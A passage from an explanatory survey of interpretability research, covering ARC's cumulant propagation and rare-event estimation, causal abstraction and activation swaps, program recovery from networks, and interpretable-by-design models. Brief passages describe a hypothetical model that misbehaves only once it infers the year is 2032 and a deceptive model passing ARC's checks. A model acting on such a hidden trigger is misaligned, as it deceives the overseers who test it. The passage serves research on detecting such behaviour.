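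People would not have to read the explanation, since only the estimator uses it. In the discussion below *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), Paul Christiano gives the example of a chess program. If a user asked how likely the program was to win, the estimator would give a lower number in positions where the program was not trying to win, but it would never report that the program was not trying. So people would need to understand only the question and the number, though they would also have to choose the right question, which is harder outside chess.

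### Following a distribution through a ReLU layer

ARC's main method is cumulant propagation, which carries a single description of all the inputs through the network. Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure departures from a normal distribution, for which they are all zero. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) develops the method for networks of any depth, but the max network is enough to show the steps.

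The inputs a and b each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0. The first step is to form the weighted sums b, −b and a − b. This step involves no approximation. The variances of the sums are 1, 1 and 2, and the covariance of b and −b, for example, is −1.

The next step applies the ReLU. The means become 0.399, 0.399 and 0.564, and the variances 0.341, 0.341 and 0.682, all from exact formulas. For the covariances, Wu and colleagues use a Hermite expansion, which rewrites the ReLU as a sum of polynomials suited to the normal distribution. If zᵢ and zⱼ are two of the weighted sums,

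Cov[ReLU(zᵢ), ReLU(zⱼ)] = Σ (1/k!) × hᵢₖ × hⱼₖ × Cov(zᵢ, zⱼ)ᵏ, for k = 1, 2, 3, …,

where hᵢₖ is the ReLU's k-th Hermite coefficient, given the mean and variance of zᵢ. For b and −b the first four terms are −0.25, 0.080, 0 and 0.007. They add up to −0.164, close to the exact covariance of −0.159.

The last step combines the three neurons into the output, ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b) + ReLU(a − b). With exact covariances, this gives the correct mean of 0.564 and variance of 0.682.

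The approximation starts to matter when we add a second layer. Suppose this layer applies a ReLU to the first layer's output, so that the network returns the largest of a, b and 0. If we treat the first layer's output as normal, we estimate the mean of the second layer's output as 0.6855. The true mean is 0.6810. The estimate is off because the larger of two normal numbers has a slightly lopsided distribution. Including the third-order cumulant, 0.077, which measures this lopsidedness, brings the estimate to 0.6815 and removes about nine-tenths of the error.

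The estimate is more accurate for wide random networks because their neurons are only weakly related. In a network with n neurons per layer, the covariances between different neurons are typically around 1/√n, so the later terms of the sum quickly become negligible. A neuron's covariance with itself does not shrink, so Wu and colleagues had to add a separate correction for such cases. When they removed this correction and a related one, the error stopped falling with width. With both corrections, tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error proportional to 1/nᴷ. Raising K means tracking many more cumulants, since a layer of 256 neurons has about 16.8 million combinations of three.

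### What the method achieves on random networks

Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks of width 256 with random weights. Given a network's weights, the algorithm estimated the network's mean outputs over normally distributed inputs. With four hidden layers, the best versions matched sampling's accuracy with between a tenth and a hundredth of the arithmetic, and in some cases less than a hundredth. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about a thousandfold. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants.

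The team also proved that, for a fixed depth and high enough accuracy, the advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the width. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, so the evidence for ReLU networks is experimental.

The results for rare events matter more for ARC's purpose. The researchers replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 when a neuron's total exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, which turns the mean output into a probability. They limited the algorithm to about as much arithmetic as 5,695 runs of the network. In that many samples, an event with a probability of one in 570,000 would almost certainly not occur, so sampling would estimate its probability as zero. The algorithm's typical error at such probabilities was under 30 per cent. It did better than every other method tested until the events were nearly a hundred times rarer.

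These algorithms use fewer arithmetic operations than sampling, but according to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), they often take longer to run because nobody has seriously optimised them for real hardware. Better code would probably fix the slowness.

The restriction to untrained networks is more serious. In a random network, departures from the normal distribution are small, and the low-order ones matter most. Training can make a few high-order departures important, and an algorithm that drops all high-order departures would miss what the network had learned. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, which is still missing, would update the estimator's advice after each training step so that it tracks the departures that have become important.

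The work is incomplete even for random networks, which are the base case. ARC's methods break down as depth grows, so its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms, starting with random networks of eight hidden layers. Deduction has done better on some other random problems. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) reports that it roughly matches or beats sampling at counting the solutions of random logic puzzles and at measuring the region where many random linear conditions all hold. It still does worse than sampling on the permanent, a quantity similar to a determinant, for random matrices of zeros and ones.

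The team also used its estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary gradient descent. In principle, such training could penalise a dangerous event that never appears in the data, which ordinary training can't do.

### Rare outputs of language models

Low-probability estimation means estimating probabilities too small to measure by ordinary sampling. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) motivates it with the example of a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. To trigger the bad behaviour directly, testers would have to forge convincing documents from 2032. With a good estimator, they could instead randomise the details they can't guess, such as the name of the president. Some combinations would trigger the bad behaviour, and the estimator would detect that risk even if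 no sampled document did so.

For language models, methods based on sampling have so far worked better than methods that rely on the model's internals. Hilton and a colleague took small transformers with one to four layers and chose words that each model ranked first on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. Each method had roughly the computation of 100,000 runs to estimate how often this happened. The best method that relied on internals split the activations of the last hidden layer into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent. This turns n samples into n² artificial ones, and it beat plain sampling. Importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the rare word more likely and then corrects for the skew, did better still.

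The sampling methods have since improved. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) divides the path to a rare output into levels. If a tenth of the samples at each level reach the next, nine levels lead to an event with a probability of one in a billion, and no level requires a rare observation. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) keeps a population of partial runs, resamples them at checkpoints, and proves that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

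The method with levels multiplies probabilities, as ARC's example of the three conditions does, but it measures each one among samples that have already passed the earlier levels, so it doesn't have to assume independence. It needs a score that rises as samples get closer to the event. If a model checks for a secret password, the score might not rise until the whole password appears, and then only knowledge of the model's internals would help. Such cases are the best argument for ARC's approach, but no experiment on a language model has yet shown it outperforming sampling in one.

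### Three tiny trained networks

ARC's AlgZoo collection tests whether deduction works on trained networks. The smallest network ARC analysed has ten parameters. It takes two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, and has to give the position of the second-largest, which here is the smaller. Its two hidden neurons first process x₀, then process x₁ together with their own previous activations. Their final activations determine a score for each position.

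The researchers built a perfect version by hand, which is easier to follow. After the first number, its neurons contain ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀). After the second they contain

ReLU(x₁ − ReLU(x₀) + ReLU(−x₀)) = ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and
ReLU(ReLU(x₀) − ReLU(−x₀) − x₁) = ReLU(x₀ − x₁),

by the same identity that makes the max network work. The score for the second position minus the score for the first is 2(x₀ − x₁). For the numbers 2 and 1 the difference is 2, so the network correctly picks the second position.

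The trained network has the same pattern of positive and negative weights, but their sizes are uneven. The difference between its scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and change from one linear region to another. Since the network has no biases, these regions are six wedges that meet at the origin. In four of them, checking which coefficient is larger is enough to prove that every answer is right. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the answer should switch. Every answer in those two wedges would be right only if a₀ equaled a₁, but the coefficients differ by about one part in 2,048.

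The error rate follows from geometry. In each of these wedges, the small difference tilts the line where the network switches its answer. The tilt is about 1/4,096 of a radian per wedge, or 1/2,048 in total. A pair of independent standard normal numbers is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, and a full circle is 2π radians. The network should therefore be wrong about once in 2π × 2,048 inputs, or once in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate this closely by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

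ARC uses surprise accounting to judge whether such an explanation is complete, measuring in bits the coincidences it leaves unexplained. A yes-or-no check that could easily have gone the other way adds one bit. The researchers checked the signs of ten parameters and whether four of them were larger or smaller than 1 in size, which adds 14 bits. Comparing the coefficients in the four easy wedges adds 4 more. In each of two other wedges, two numbers were equal to within one part in 2,048, which adds 11 bits per wedge, or 22 in all. The total is 40 bits, and the error rate adds almost nothing because the prediction agrees with the measurement. ARC counts a network as fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. Forty seems plausible for that number, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal, but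 nobody has measured it.

Examining the regions one by one soon becomes impractical, because their number can grow exponentially with the network's depth. The 32-parameter network, which is 98.5 per cent accurate on three numbers, already has so many that ARC doesn't accept a list of them as an explanation. The researchers used approximate symmetries to group similar regions and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. They are less sure that this amounts to a full understanding.

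The 432-parameter network takes ten numbers, has 16 hidden neurons and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. The researchers looked for what its individual neurons compute and found that two keep a running maximum. When a new number x arrives, neuron 2's activation becomes the sum of the previous activations of neurons 2 and 4, and neuron 4's becomes ReLU(x − that sum). For the sequence 1, 3, 2, their activations are (0, 1), then (1, 2), then (3, 0), and they always add up to the largest number so far. Three more neurons compare the latest number with maxima, two of which leave out one earlier number. Leaving out a number is useful because, if it is the largest, the second-largest becomes the maximum. ARC hand-built a network with 22 hidden neurons that uses all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99 per cent of the time.

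The analysis stopped after the first five neurons. Most of the other 11 have dense connections, and the researchers could not match them to parts of the handmade network. The descriptions of the first five were also approximate, and nobody had worked out how the errors add up. This explanation, which many people would call good, doesn't predict the 95.3 per cent, and a reader can't tell how much of the network's success comes from the neurons it leaves out.

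Outsiders have taken the analysis somewhat further since January 2026. Keane found that when the largest number comes before the second-largest, the distance between them determines which neurons the ReLU blocks. Once this pattern is known, the steps that follow reduce to a single matrix, much as a ReLU network becomes linear within one region. Keane wrote that this explanation was incomplete. In August, Christiano said that explaining the AlgZoo models would still be a huge milestone for ARC. At the end of that month, Hilton described the easier target of matching sampling on such models as "surprisingly difficult".

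A commenter on Christiano's announcement says the problem is solved. The commenter's private program reportedly calculates the accuracy of the 432-parameter network from its weights as 0.953019, exactly the figure that sampling gave. But sampling would need about 45 billion runs to reduce the standard error to 0.000001, so an independent calculation would normally differ from the sampled figure in the last digits. The exact match suggests that the program sorted the sample's errors by type rather than calculating how common they are, though nobody else can check this without the code.

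### Christiano's two bets

Christiano says the programme rests on two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. If a simulation of billiard balls leaves more balls on one side of the table than expected, mathematicians and physicists assume there is a reason, and in such cases they have nearly always found one. Christiano sees no fundamental difference between such a simulation and a network with trillions of parameters, and thinks this bet is very likely to succeed.

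The second bet is that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it. Gradient descent finds behaviours that no person could design, and ARC hopes a similar search, running alongside it, can find explanations for them. Christiano puts the odds of this at "less than 50-50". He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. By his estimate, ARC's work over the next few years might reduce a 20 per cent risk of an AI takeover to 19.6 per cent. If the bets are wrong, he thinks ARC has a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

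The result on random networks has little bearing on the second bet, because those networks have learned nothing, so the explanation π is empty and there is nothing to search for. The AlgZoo networks do test the bet, and several researchers have failed to explain what a network with 432 parameters learned in training. But they worked largely by hand, whereas ARC is betting on an automatic search that does not exist yet. Winer admits that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem in which the estimator needs advice about structure, and says that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

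Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, became very sceptical of its agenda and explained why in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025). A language model learns that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but no deduction from its weights can show why the world is like that, so an explanation has to take some facts as given. But if an explanation can take that fact as given, it might also take as given that "this model behaves well whenever people ask it to", and a deceptive model would then pass.

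Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC had changed its position. It now aims to explain everything that happens inside a computation and to accept facts as given only when they describe the data. ARC would also prefer simple facts in its search. The fact about "Barack" is simple, whereas the claim that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model. This distinguishes more clearly than before between what ARC must explain and what it can accept, but it makes the goal more ambitious, because ARC can no longer set aside anything inside the network as too hard to explain. ARC has left the problem of separating facts about the data from the network's own reasoning for later.

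Readers of Christiano's announcement raised other objections. One pointed out that compact explanations of how AI systems do difficult things could help people build more capable systems, a danger Christiano's post does not address. Another argued that whether a system serves people's intentions depends on what they meant, on the circumstances and on what happens afterwards, none of which is in the weights. A third asked how ARC would ensure that a property keeps its intended meaning when it becomes a training target. Christiano replied to the third reader that ARC is working first on explaining computations, where the meaning is exactly defined. He has ideas about how to use observable effects to point to properties that nobody can define, but calls this "far from a complete story".

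## Matching a trained network to a causal model or program

ARC's explanations only have to be usable by an algorithm. Researchers in causal abstraction instead start with a causal model or short program that people already understand, and test whether a trained network implements it. Matching outputs don't prove that it does, because quite different procedures can give the same answers.

### Causal models and interventions

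A structural causal model is a set of variables, each computed from other variables by a rule called its mechanism. An intervention fixes a variable at some value regardless of its mechanism, while the other variables are still computed by theirs. If rain wets the pavement and people slip on wet pavement, hosing the pavement down is an intervention that makes people slip but doesn't cause rain.

A neural network is also a causal model, with neurons as variables and weights as mechanisms. In the max network, given the input (2, 1), setting the third activation to 0 instead of 1 changes the output from 2 to 1. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines when a simpler causal model correctly describes a network.

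The definition requires an alignment. This assigns each variable of the simple model its own group of neurons, along with a function τ that translates their activations into values of the variable. The simple model H is an abstraction of the network L if, for every input x and every intervention i that has a counterpart in H,

τ(L with i, run on x) = H with τ(i), run on τ(x).

Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the simple model.

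Two simple models both compute the same function as the max network. The first computes D, the amount by which a exceeds b (or 0 if it doesn't), and outputs b + D. The second checks whether a is larger, then outputs a if it is and b if not. We align the third neuron, ReLU(a − b), with D in the first model and with the yes-or-no result in the second. We then run the network on (2, 1) but set that neuron to 4, its activation at (5, 1). The first model predicts 1 + 4 = 5. The second predicts 2, because a is larger in both inputs and the result stays "yes". The network outputs 5, so the second model does not correctly describe how the network works, although it gives the right maximum for every input.

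This kind of mismatch is easy to overlook. Geiger and colleagues present the yes-or-no model as an abstraction of a differently wired network, which outputs half the sum of ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a) and ReLU(a + b). But if the network runs on (2, 1) with its first two activations replaced by those from (5, 1), it outputs ½(4 + 0 + 3) = 3.5, while the model again predicts 2.

### Swapping activations between inputs

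In an interchange intervention, the new activations come from a run on a second input. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use the example of a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that it first forms S = x + y, stores S in a certain group of neurons, and then adds z. The test has four steps:

1. Run the network on the base input, (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
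2. Run it on the source input, (4, 5, 6), and record the activations of the chosen neurons. If the hypothesis is right, they encode 9.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, with the recorded activations in place of the original ones.
4. Compare the output with the causal model's prediction, 9 + 3 = 12.

An output of 6 would suggest that the network doesn't use these neurons, and an output of 15 would suggest that they hold the full sum. But an output of 12 does not confirm the hypothesis on its own. Each source digit is 3 more than the base digit, so neurons that held y + z would also lead to 12 (1 + 11), as would neurons that held x + z (2 + 10). With (4, 6, 9) as the source, the predicted outputs differ: 13 if the neurons hold x + y, 16 if they hold y + z, and 15 if they hold x + z. The definition therefore requires a match for every pair of inputs, which means a million swaps for three digits.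 It also requires a similar test for the neurons that hold z.

Few trained networks match a causal model perfectly. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the causal model give the same output. If they agree on 900,000 of a million swaps, the score is 0.9.

Swaps provide information that other tools don't. A probe, a small model trained to read a quantity from activations, may find something the network stores but never uses. Attribution can score how much a group of neurons influences the output, but the score doesn't show that the neurons hold x + y.

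In the same paper, Geiger and colleagues trained two networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combined words such as "every", "no" and "not" in complicated ways. BERT, a transformer, was right on 88 per cent of new examples, and its activations partly matched a causal model that compares the sentences phrase by phrase. A simpler recurrent network was right on only 46 per cent and showed no such match. This difference is what one would expect if BERT had learned something like the causal model.

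### Looking for directions instead of neurons

A network may spread a variable over several neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with two hidden neurons that compute "p and q", where 1 stands for true and 0 for false:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q
h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q
output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

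A positive output means "true", and only p = q = 1 produces one. To test whether h₁ stores p, we run the network on (0, 1) with h₁ taken from (1, 1), where it is 0.60. If h₁ stored p, the output would now be "true". It is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false". Rotating the axes by 20 degrees solves the problem, because the new coordinates are p and q themselves:

0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = p
−0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = q

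Swapping the first of these coordinates and rotating back gives exactly the activations for (1, 1), and the output is "true".

Distributed alignment search finds such rotations automatically. It computes

new activations = R⁻¹[P₀R h(base) + P₁R h(source)],

where h is the list of activations, R is the rotation, P₁ keeps the coordinates that are supposed to hold the variable, and P₀ keeps all the others. Gradient descent adjusts R until the outputs after swaps match the causal model as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed.

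The search reached 100 per cent on two tasks, but further analysis supported the proposed match in only one. In that task, a small network received two pairs of objects and judged whether the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. It stored whether each pair matched, and the researchers could not break this down into representations of the individual objects. In the other task, a language model seemed to store whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", but closer analysis showed that it stored the identities of the two words. Moving both identities into another run also moves the relation between the words, so every swap succeeded even though the model had not yet worked out the relation at that point. A perfect score therefore does not rule out a simpler explanation, which has to be tested separately.

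### Testing four hypotheses on Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, extended the search to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. Their version also learns how many coordinates a variable needs. The researchers told Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between, for example, $1.30 and $8.55, and then gave it a price. Alpaca was right 85 per cent of the time. The researchers wrote four causal models that each solve the task perfectly.

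| Causal model | What it stores on the way to the answer | Best score | Score with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
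| Bracket identity | The two limits as a pair | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

For example, the base might have an amount of $3.50 with limits of $1.30 and $8.55, and the source an amount of $2 with limits of $4 and $9. The left boundary model predicts that moving its variable from the source to the base will change the answer from yes to no.

These scores are the highest across all layers and word positions tested, from the best of three runs, which inflates every candidate's score. As a control, the researchers ran the search on a network of the same design with random weights and found alignments that scored up to 0.69, roughly what a program would score by always giving the most common answer. Scores of 0.70 and 0.72 are therefore very weak evidence for the last two models.

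The evidence for the boundary checks is much better because the alignments still worked when the task changed. An alignment learned with limits of $5.49 and $8.49 scored 0.95 with limits of $2.51 and $5.51. Alignments scored 0.83 both when irrelevant text preceded the question and when the answers were "True" and "False". The random network's alignments fell to zero in such tests.

The scores do not show whether Alpaca uses one boundary variable or two. The two causal models are compatible, since the first is only less specific about how the network checks the upper limit. Even a perfect score would not rule out other causal models that fit equally well, a problem that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines. The search is also limited to hypotheses that someone has thought of.

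### Evidence from other models

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) later compared methods on four tasks and five models, and found that distributed alignment search was the best at locating causal variables. The directions found by sparse autoencoders were no better than single neurons. The gap between the two methods is partly to be expected, because distributed alignment search is trained on the hypothesis being tested, while sparse autoencoders are trained without one.

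*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a contest on the same benchmark and reports substantial improvements from methods that replace the rotation with a nonlinear mapping. These higher scores are harder to interpret, since a flexible enough mapping could do part of the computation itself. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) cites research on how such mappings weaken the conclusions one can draw from a match. It also objects that interchange intervention accuracy compares only outputs and ignores the causal model's variables, mechanisms and connections.

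*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) first describes a network's encoding of a sequence as a combination of items and their positions, then edits single items. In small networks that manipulate sequences of letters, these edits had the intended effect almost every time. Because the method does not train on successful swaps, this result is stronger evidence than an equally high score from a search that optimises for it, though the networks are far simpler than Alpaca.

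In larger language models, researchers have mostly tested one narrow ability at a time. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses distributed alignment search to study how language models choose the right pronoun for a person. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) concludes that Llama reasons about cyclic concepts using base-10 addition, which fits the earlier evidence that models don't always use the circles in their activations to calculate.

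A swap can put a network in a state that no real input would produce, as can steering a model to a point between two weekdays. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) deals with this problem. In the addition example the danger is small, because the network would also compute S = 9 with z = 3 for the input (4, 5, 3).

### Programs that compile into transformers

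The same tests apply to programs, because any program can be written as a causal model (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). The model's variables are the program's intermediate results.

RASP is a programming language from 2021 whose operations resemble those of a transformer. "Select" picks which positions in a sequence each position draws on, and "aggregate" combines the information from them. Together they correspond to attention. Element-wise operations then transform the result at each position separately, as ordinary layers of neurons do. To find the most frequent letter in "abaca", a program can aggregate over all the letters, which gives a share of 0.6 for a and 0.2 each for b and c, and output the letter with the largest share.

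A compiler called Tracr turns RASP programs into the weights of a transformer. Researchers therefore know the correct explanation of the network in advance and can check whether an interpretability tool finds it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes one collection of 121 RASP programs and another of 86 with their compiled networks.

Trained networks, however, are rarely as orderly as compiled ones. The compiler gives different intermediate results perpendicular directions, and a position either attends to another or gives it no attention. A tool that works on compiled networks may therefore fail on trained ones, so some researchers convert compiled networks into versions whose weights look more like those produced by training.

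### From recurrent networks to Python

Recovering a program from a trained network is much harder than compiling one. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated it for small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and pass a list of activations, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Their method, MIPS, has four steps:

1. Search for the smallest network that learns the task without mistakes.
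2. Simplify its weights in ways that preserve its outputs, and round weights that are very close to whole numbers.
3. Group the hidden states into clusters and label each cluster with bits or whole numbers. Hidden states of 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, all equal 0.2 plus a multiple of 1.5, so their labels are 1, 2, 4 and 5.
4. List how each input changes the labels, look for simple formulas that reproduce the list, and write them as a Python program.

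When the network added two binary numbers, its hidden states formed four clusters. MIPS labelled each cluster with two bits, the current digit of the answer and the carry. The resulting program sets the new carry to 1 if at least two of three bits (the old carry and the two input bits) are 1, which is the method people use on paper. The researchers then used a verification tool and some manual work to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly.

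MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, given examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30, but it failed on 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. The researchers had already discarded tasks that their networks could not learn perfectly, so the success rate for arbitrary tasks would be lower. MIPS failed when noise blurred the clusters and when a network calculated with continuous quantities, as one did to find the most common number in a list. It also failed to produce a program for finding the largest number seen so far.

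A program extracted from a network can still be hard to read. Without the simplification in step 2, the program for adding the last five numbers consisted of five complicated formulas with constants such as 198 and 483. After simplification, it stored the last five numbers and added them.

### Recovering programs from transformers

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, recovered programs from small transformers that they had trained in the ordinary way. Their method first rewrites the whole network in a variant of RASP, with a variable for every path that information can take through the layers. The rewriting is exact as long as a fixed linear step can replace each layer normalisation, an operation that rescales the activations. The method then removes every part that makes little difference to the output and,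 where possible, replaces learned tables of numbers with simple rules. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent letter, this reduced the program from 16,201,616 lines to three.

The team trained networks on sequences of up to about 50 items and tested them on sequences of 51 to 150. A recovered program counted as a success if it agreed with the network on at least 90 per cent of inputs. Where a network still worked on the longer sequences, the method succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks and on 9 of 14 formal languages (artificial languages with strict rules). It failed on all six tasks and languages where no network worked on the longer sequences.

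One of the formal languages consists of correctly nested brackets up to four deep. The recovered program compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets so far. It allows another opening bracket if fewer than four are unclosed, a closing bracket if at least one is unclosed, and the end of the sequence if none is. These rules explain why the network also works on sequences longer than those it trained on, which a list of important neurons for one input would not explain.

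The results support the conjecture that transformers can handle longer inputs when a short RASP program can solve the task. Huang and colleagues attribute the six failures to the networks, which they think probably rely on shortcuts that no short program describes. That is plausible, but the method also failed on five languages where networks had generalised to longer inputs, so a failure does not prove that no such program exists. In one case, the linear replacement for layer normalisation didn't work. The 90 per cent threshold also allows a program to differ from its network on up to one input in ten.

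Huang and colleagues doubt that a simple program could describe a whole language model, because the training data are so varied. They find it more plausible that language models contain small programs for particular tasks. One program they recovered copies text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and repeating what came next. Researchers have already found attention heads that do this in real language models. Other researchers train special transformers that convert directly into programs, which avoids having to recover a program from a trained network but leaves ordinary networks unexplained.

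### A network that plans its moves

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a larger network by hand. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network learned from rewards for solving levels, and nobody programmed it to plan.

Its hidden state has 96 channels, each a grid with one activation for every square of the board. The researchers inspected all of them and found 59 that store planned routes. For example, a high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will later move right.

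The weights between these channels show how the network builds a plan. They extend short pieces of route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and favour straight lines over turns. A wall produces a negative activation, which the same weights pass back along the route, erasing it so that an alternative can take over. If two directions compete for a square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

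Experiments confirmed that the network depends on these channels. Erasing what the 59 route channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, compared with 41.3 per cent for 37 randomly chosen route channels. Editing channels to make the network choose a different move worked 99.7 per cent of the time in one group of channels that hold the next move and 86.3 per cent of the time in those for box routes. The rate was only 53.2 per cent in those for the player's route, which have no effect while the player is pushing a box.

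The most impressive test used a much larger board than the 10 by 10 squares of training. The network's plans faded over longer distances, so the researchers multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4. They also replaced the final layer, which fits only the original board size. The network then solved a 40 by 40 level. The researchers could adjust the weights this way because they knew what the weights did.

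Still, 21 of the 96 channels have no label, and the labels describe the others only roughly. Taufeeque and colleagues predicted each channel's activations with a linear formula based on the positions of objects and the moves that followed. The correlation was 66 per cent for the box-route channels and 40 per cent even for the unlabelled ones. They consider these figures lower bounds because the formula cannot represent, for instance, routes that the network evaluated and discarded. But they have not turned their description into a program that could play Sokoban in the network's place, so there is no overall score for how many of the network's moves the description explains.

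## Building networks around parts already understood

Taufeeque and colleagues had to inspect 96 channels by hand because nobody had designed the Sokoban network to be readable. Designers can instead decide before training which parts people need to understand, and build the network so that its answers depend on those parts. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known advocate of this approach for high-stakes decisions, such as bail, parole and medical treatment.

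### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that any separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If a simple model reproduced the black box perfectly, people could use the simple model instead. If the simple model agrees with the black box only 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong.

Even close agreement doesn't show that the two models work alike. Rudin gives the example of a model that uses age and criminal record to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a second model could imitate the predictions fairly well using race. A defendant would then hear that race decided the outcome, although the original model never used it. This argument is strongest against explanations meant to imitate a whole model. Gradients and Shapley values aren't meant to do that. Rudin would call them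 "summary statistics", which is close to how Bordt and colleagues defend them.

People accept black boxes mainly because they expect them to be more accurate. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables of meaningful input features such as age and number of arrests. Her main example is a list of three rules produced by the program CORELS. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of those facts, about 73 per cent of the forms will contain at least one mistake.

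CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules.

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule must correct at least 1 per cent of the training cases to be included. Searching for the best possible list can take too long to be practical, but CORELS found it for these data in under a minute.

COMPAS is a weak comparison, though, because by Rudin's own account experts designed it without machine learning, and people could probably understand it if its owner published it. Her work on failures in New York's electrical grid is better evidence. On a fixed data set, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. Because the team could interpret the results, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

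Rudin suggests a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. She concedes that interpretable models take more computation and expertise to build, and that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision. Nobody can write a few rules for reading a scan or translating a letter, so for such tasks designers keep the network but restrict its role or its form.

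### A known formula around unknown functions

Double machine learning restricts the network's role. It uses networks, or other flexible models, to estimate side quantities, and a known formula to draw the conclusion. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, introduce it with the partially linear model

Y = θD + g(X) + U
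D = m(X) + V.

Y is an outcome, D is the treatment whose effect θ we want to know, and X is everything else on record. U and V are the parts of Y and D that X and D, and X alone, respectively leave unexplained. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) applies the model to jobs on the online marketplace MTurk. Y is the logarithm of the time it takes to fill a job, D is the logarithm of the pay, and X includes the text of the job description. Harder jobs may both pay more and fill more slowly, so comparing pay with speed directly would be misleading. Nobody knows the functions g and m for text, but a network can estimate the required quantities from examples.

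*Residual-on-Residual Regression as a Tool for Effect Estimation in Observational Data* (2026) sets out the procedure in three steps. Predict Y from X alone and subtract the prediction from the actual value, which leaves a residual. Do the same for D. Then regress the first set of residuals on the second:

θ̂ = Σ (D − m̂(X))(Y − ℓ̂(X)) / Σ (D − m̂(X))²,

where ℓ̂(X) and m̂(X) are the predictions of Y and D.

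Using both residuals makes the result much less sensitive to the networks' mistakes. Suppose the true effect is 2, D has mean 1 and variance 1 for every value of X, and every prediction is too low by 0.1. With unlimited data, a simpler method that subtracts only an estimate of g(X) from Y and regresses the rest on D gives 2.05, while the formula above gives 1.99. If the prediction errors shrink to 0.01, the results are 2.005 and 1.9999. The simpler method's error falls tenfold, but the formula's falls a hundredfold because only products of the prediction errors affect its result.

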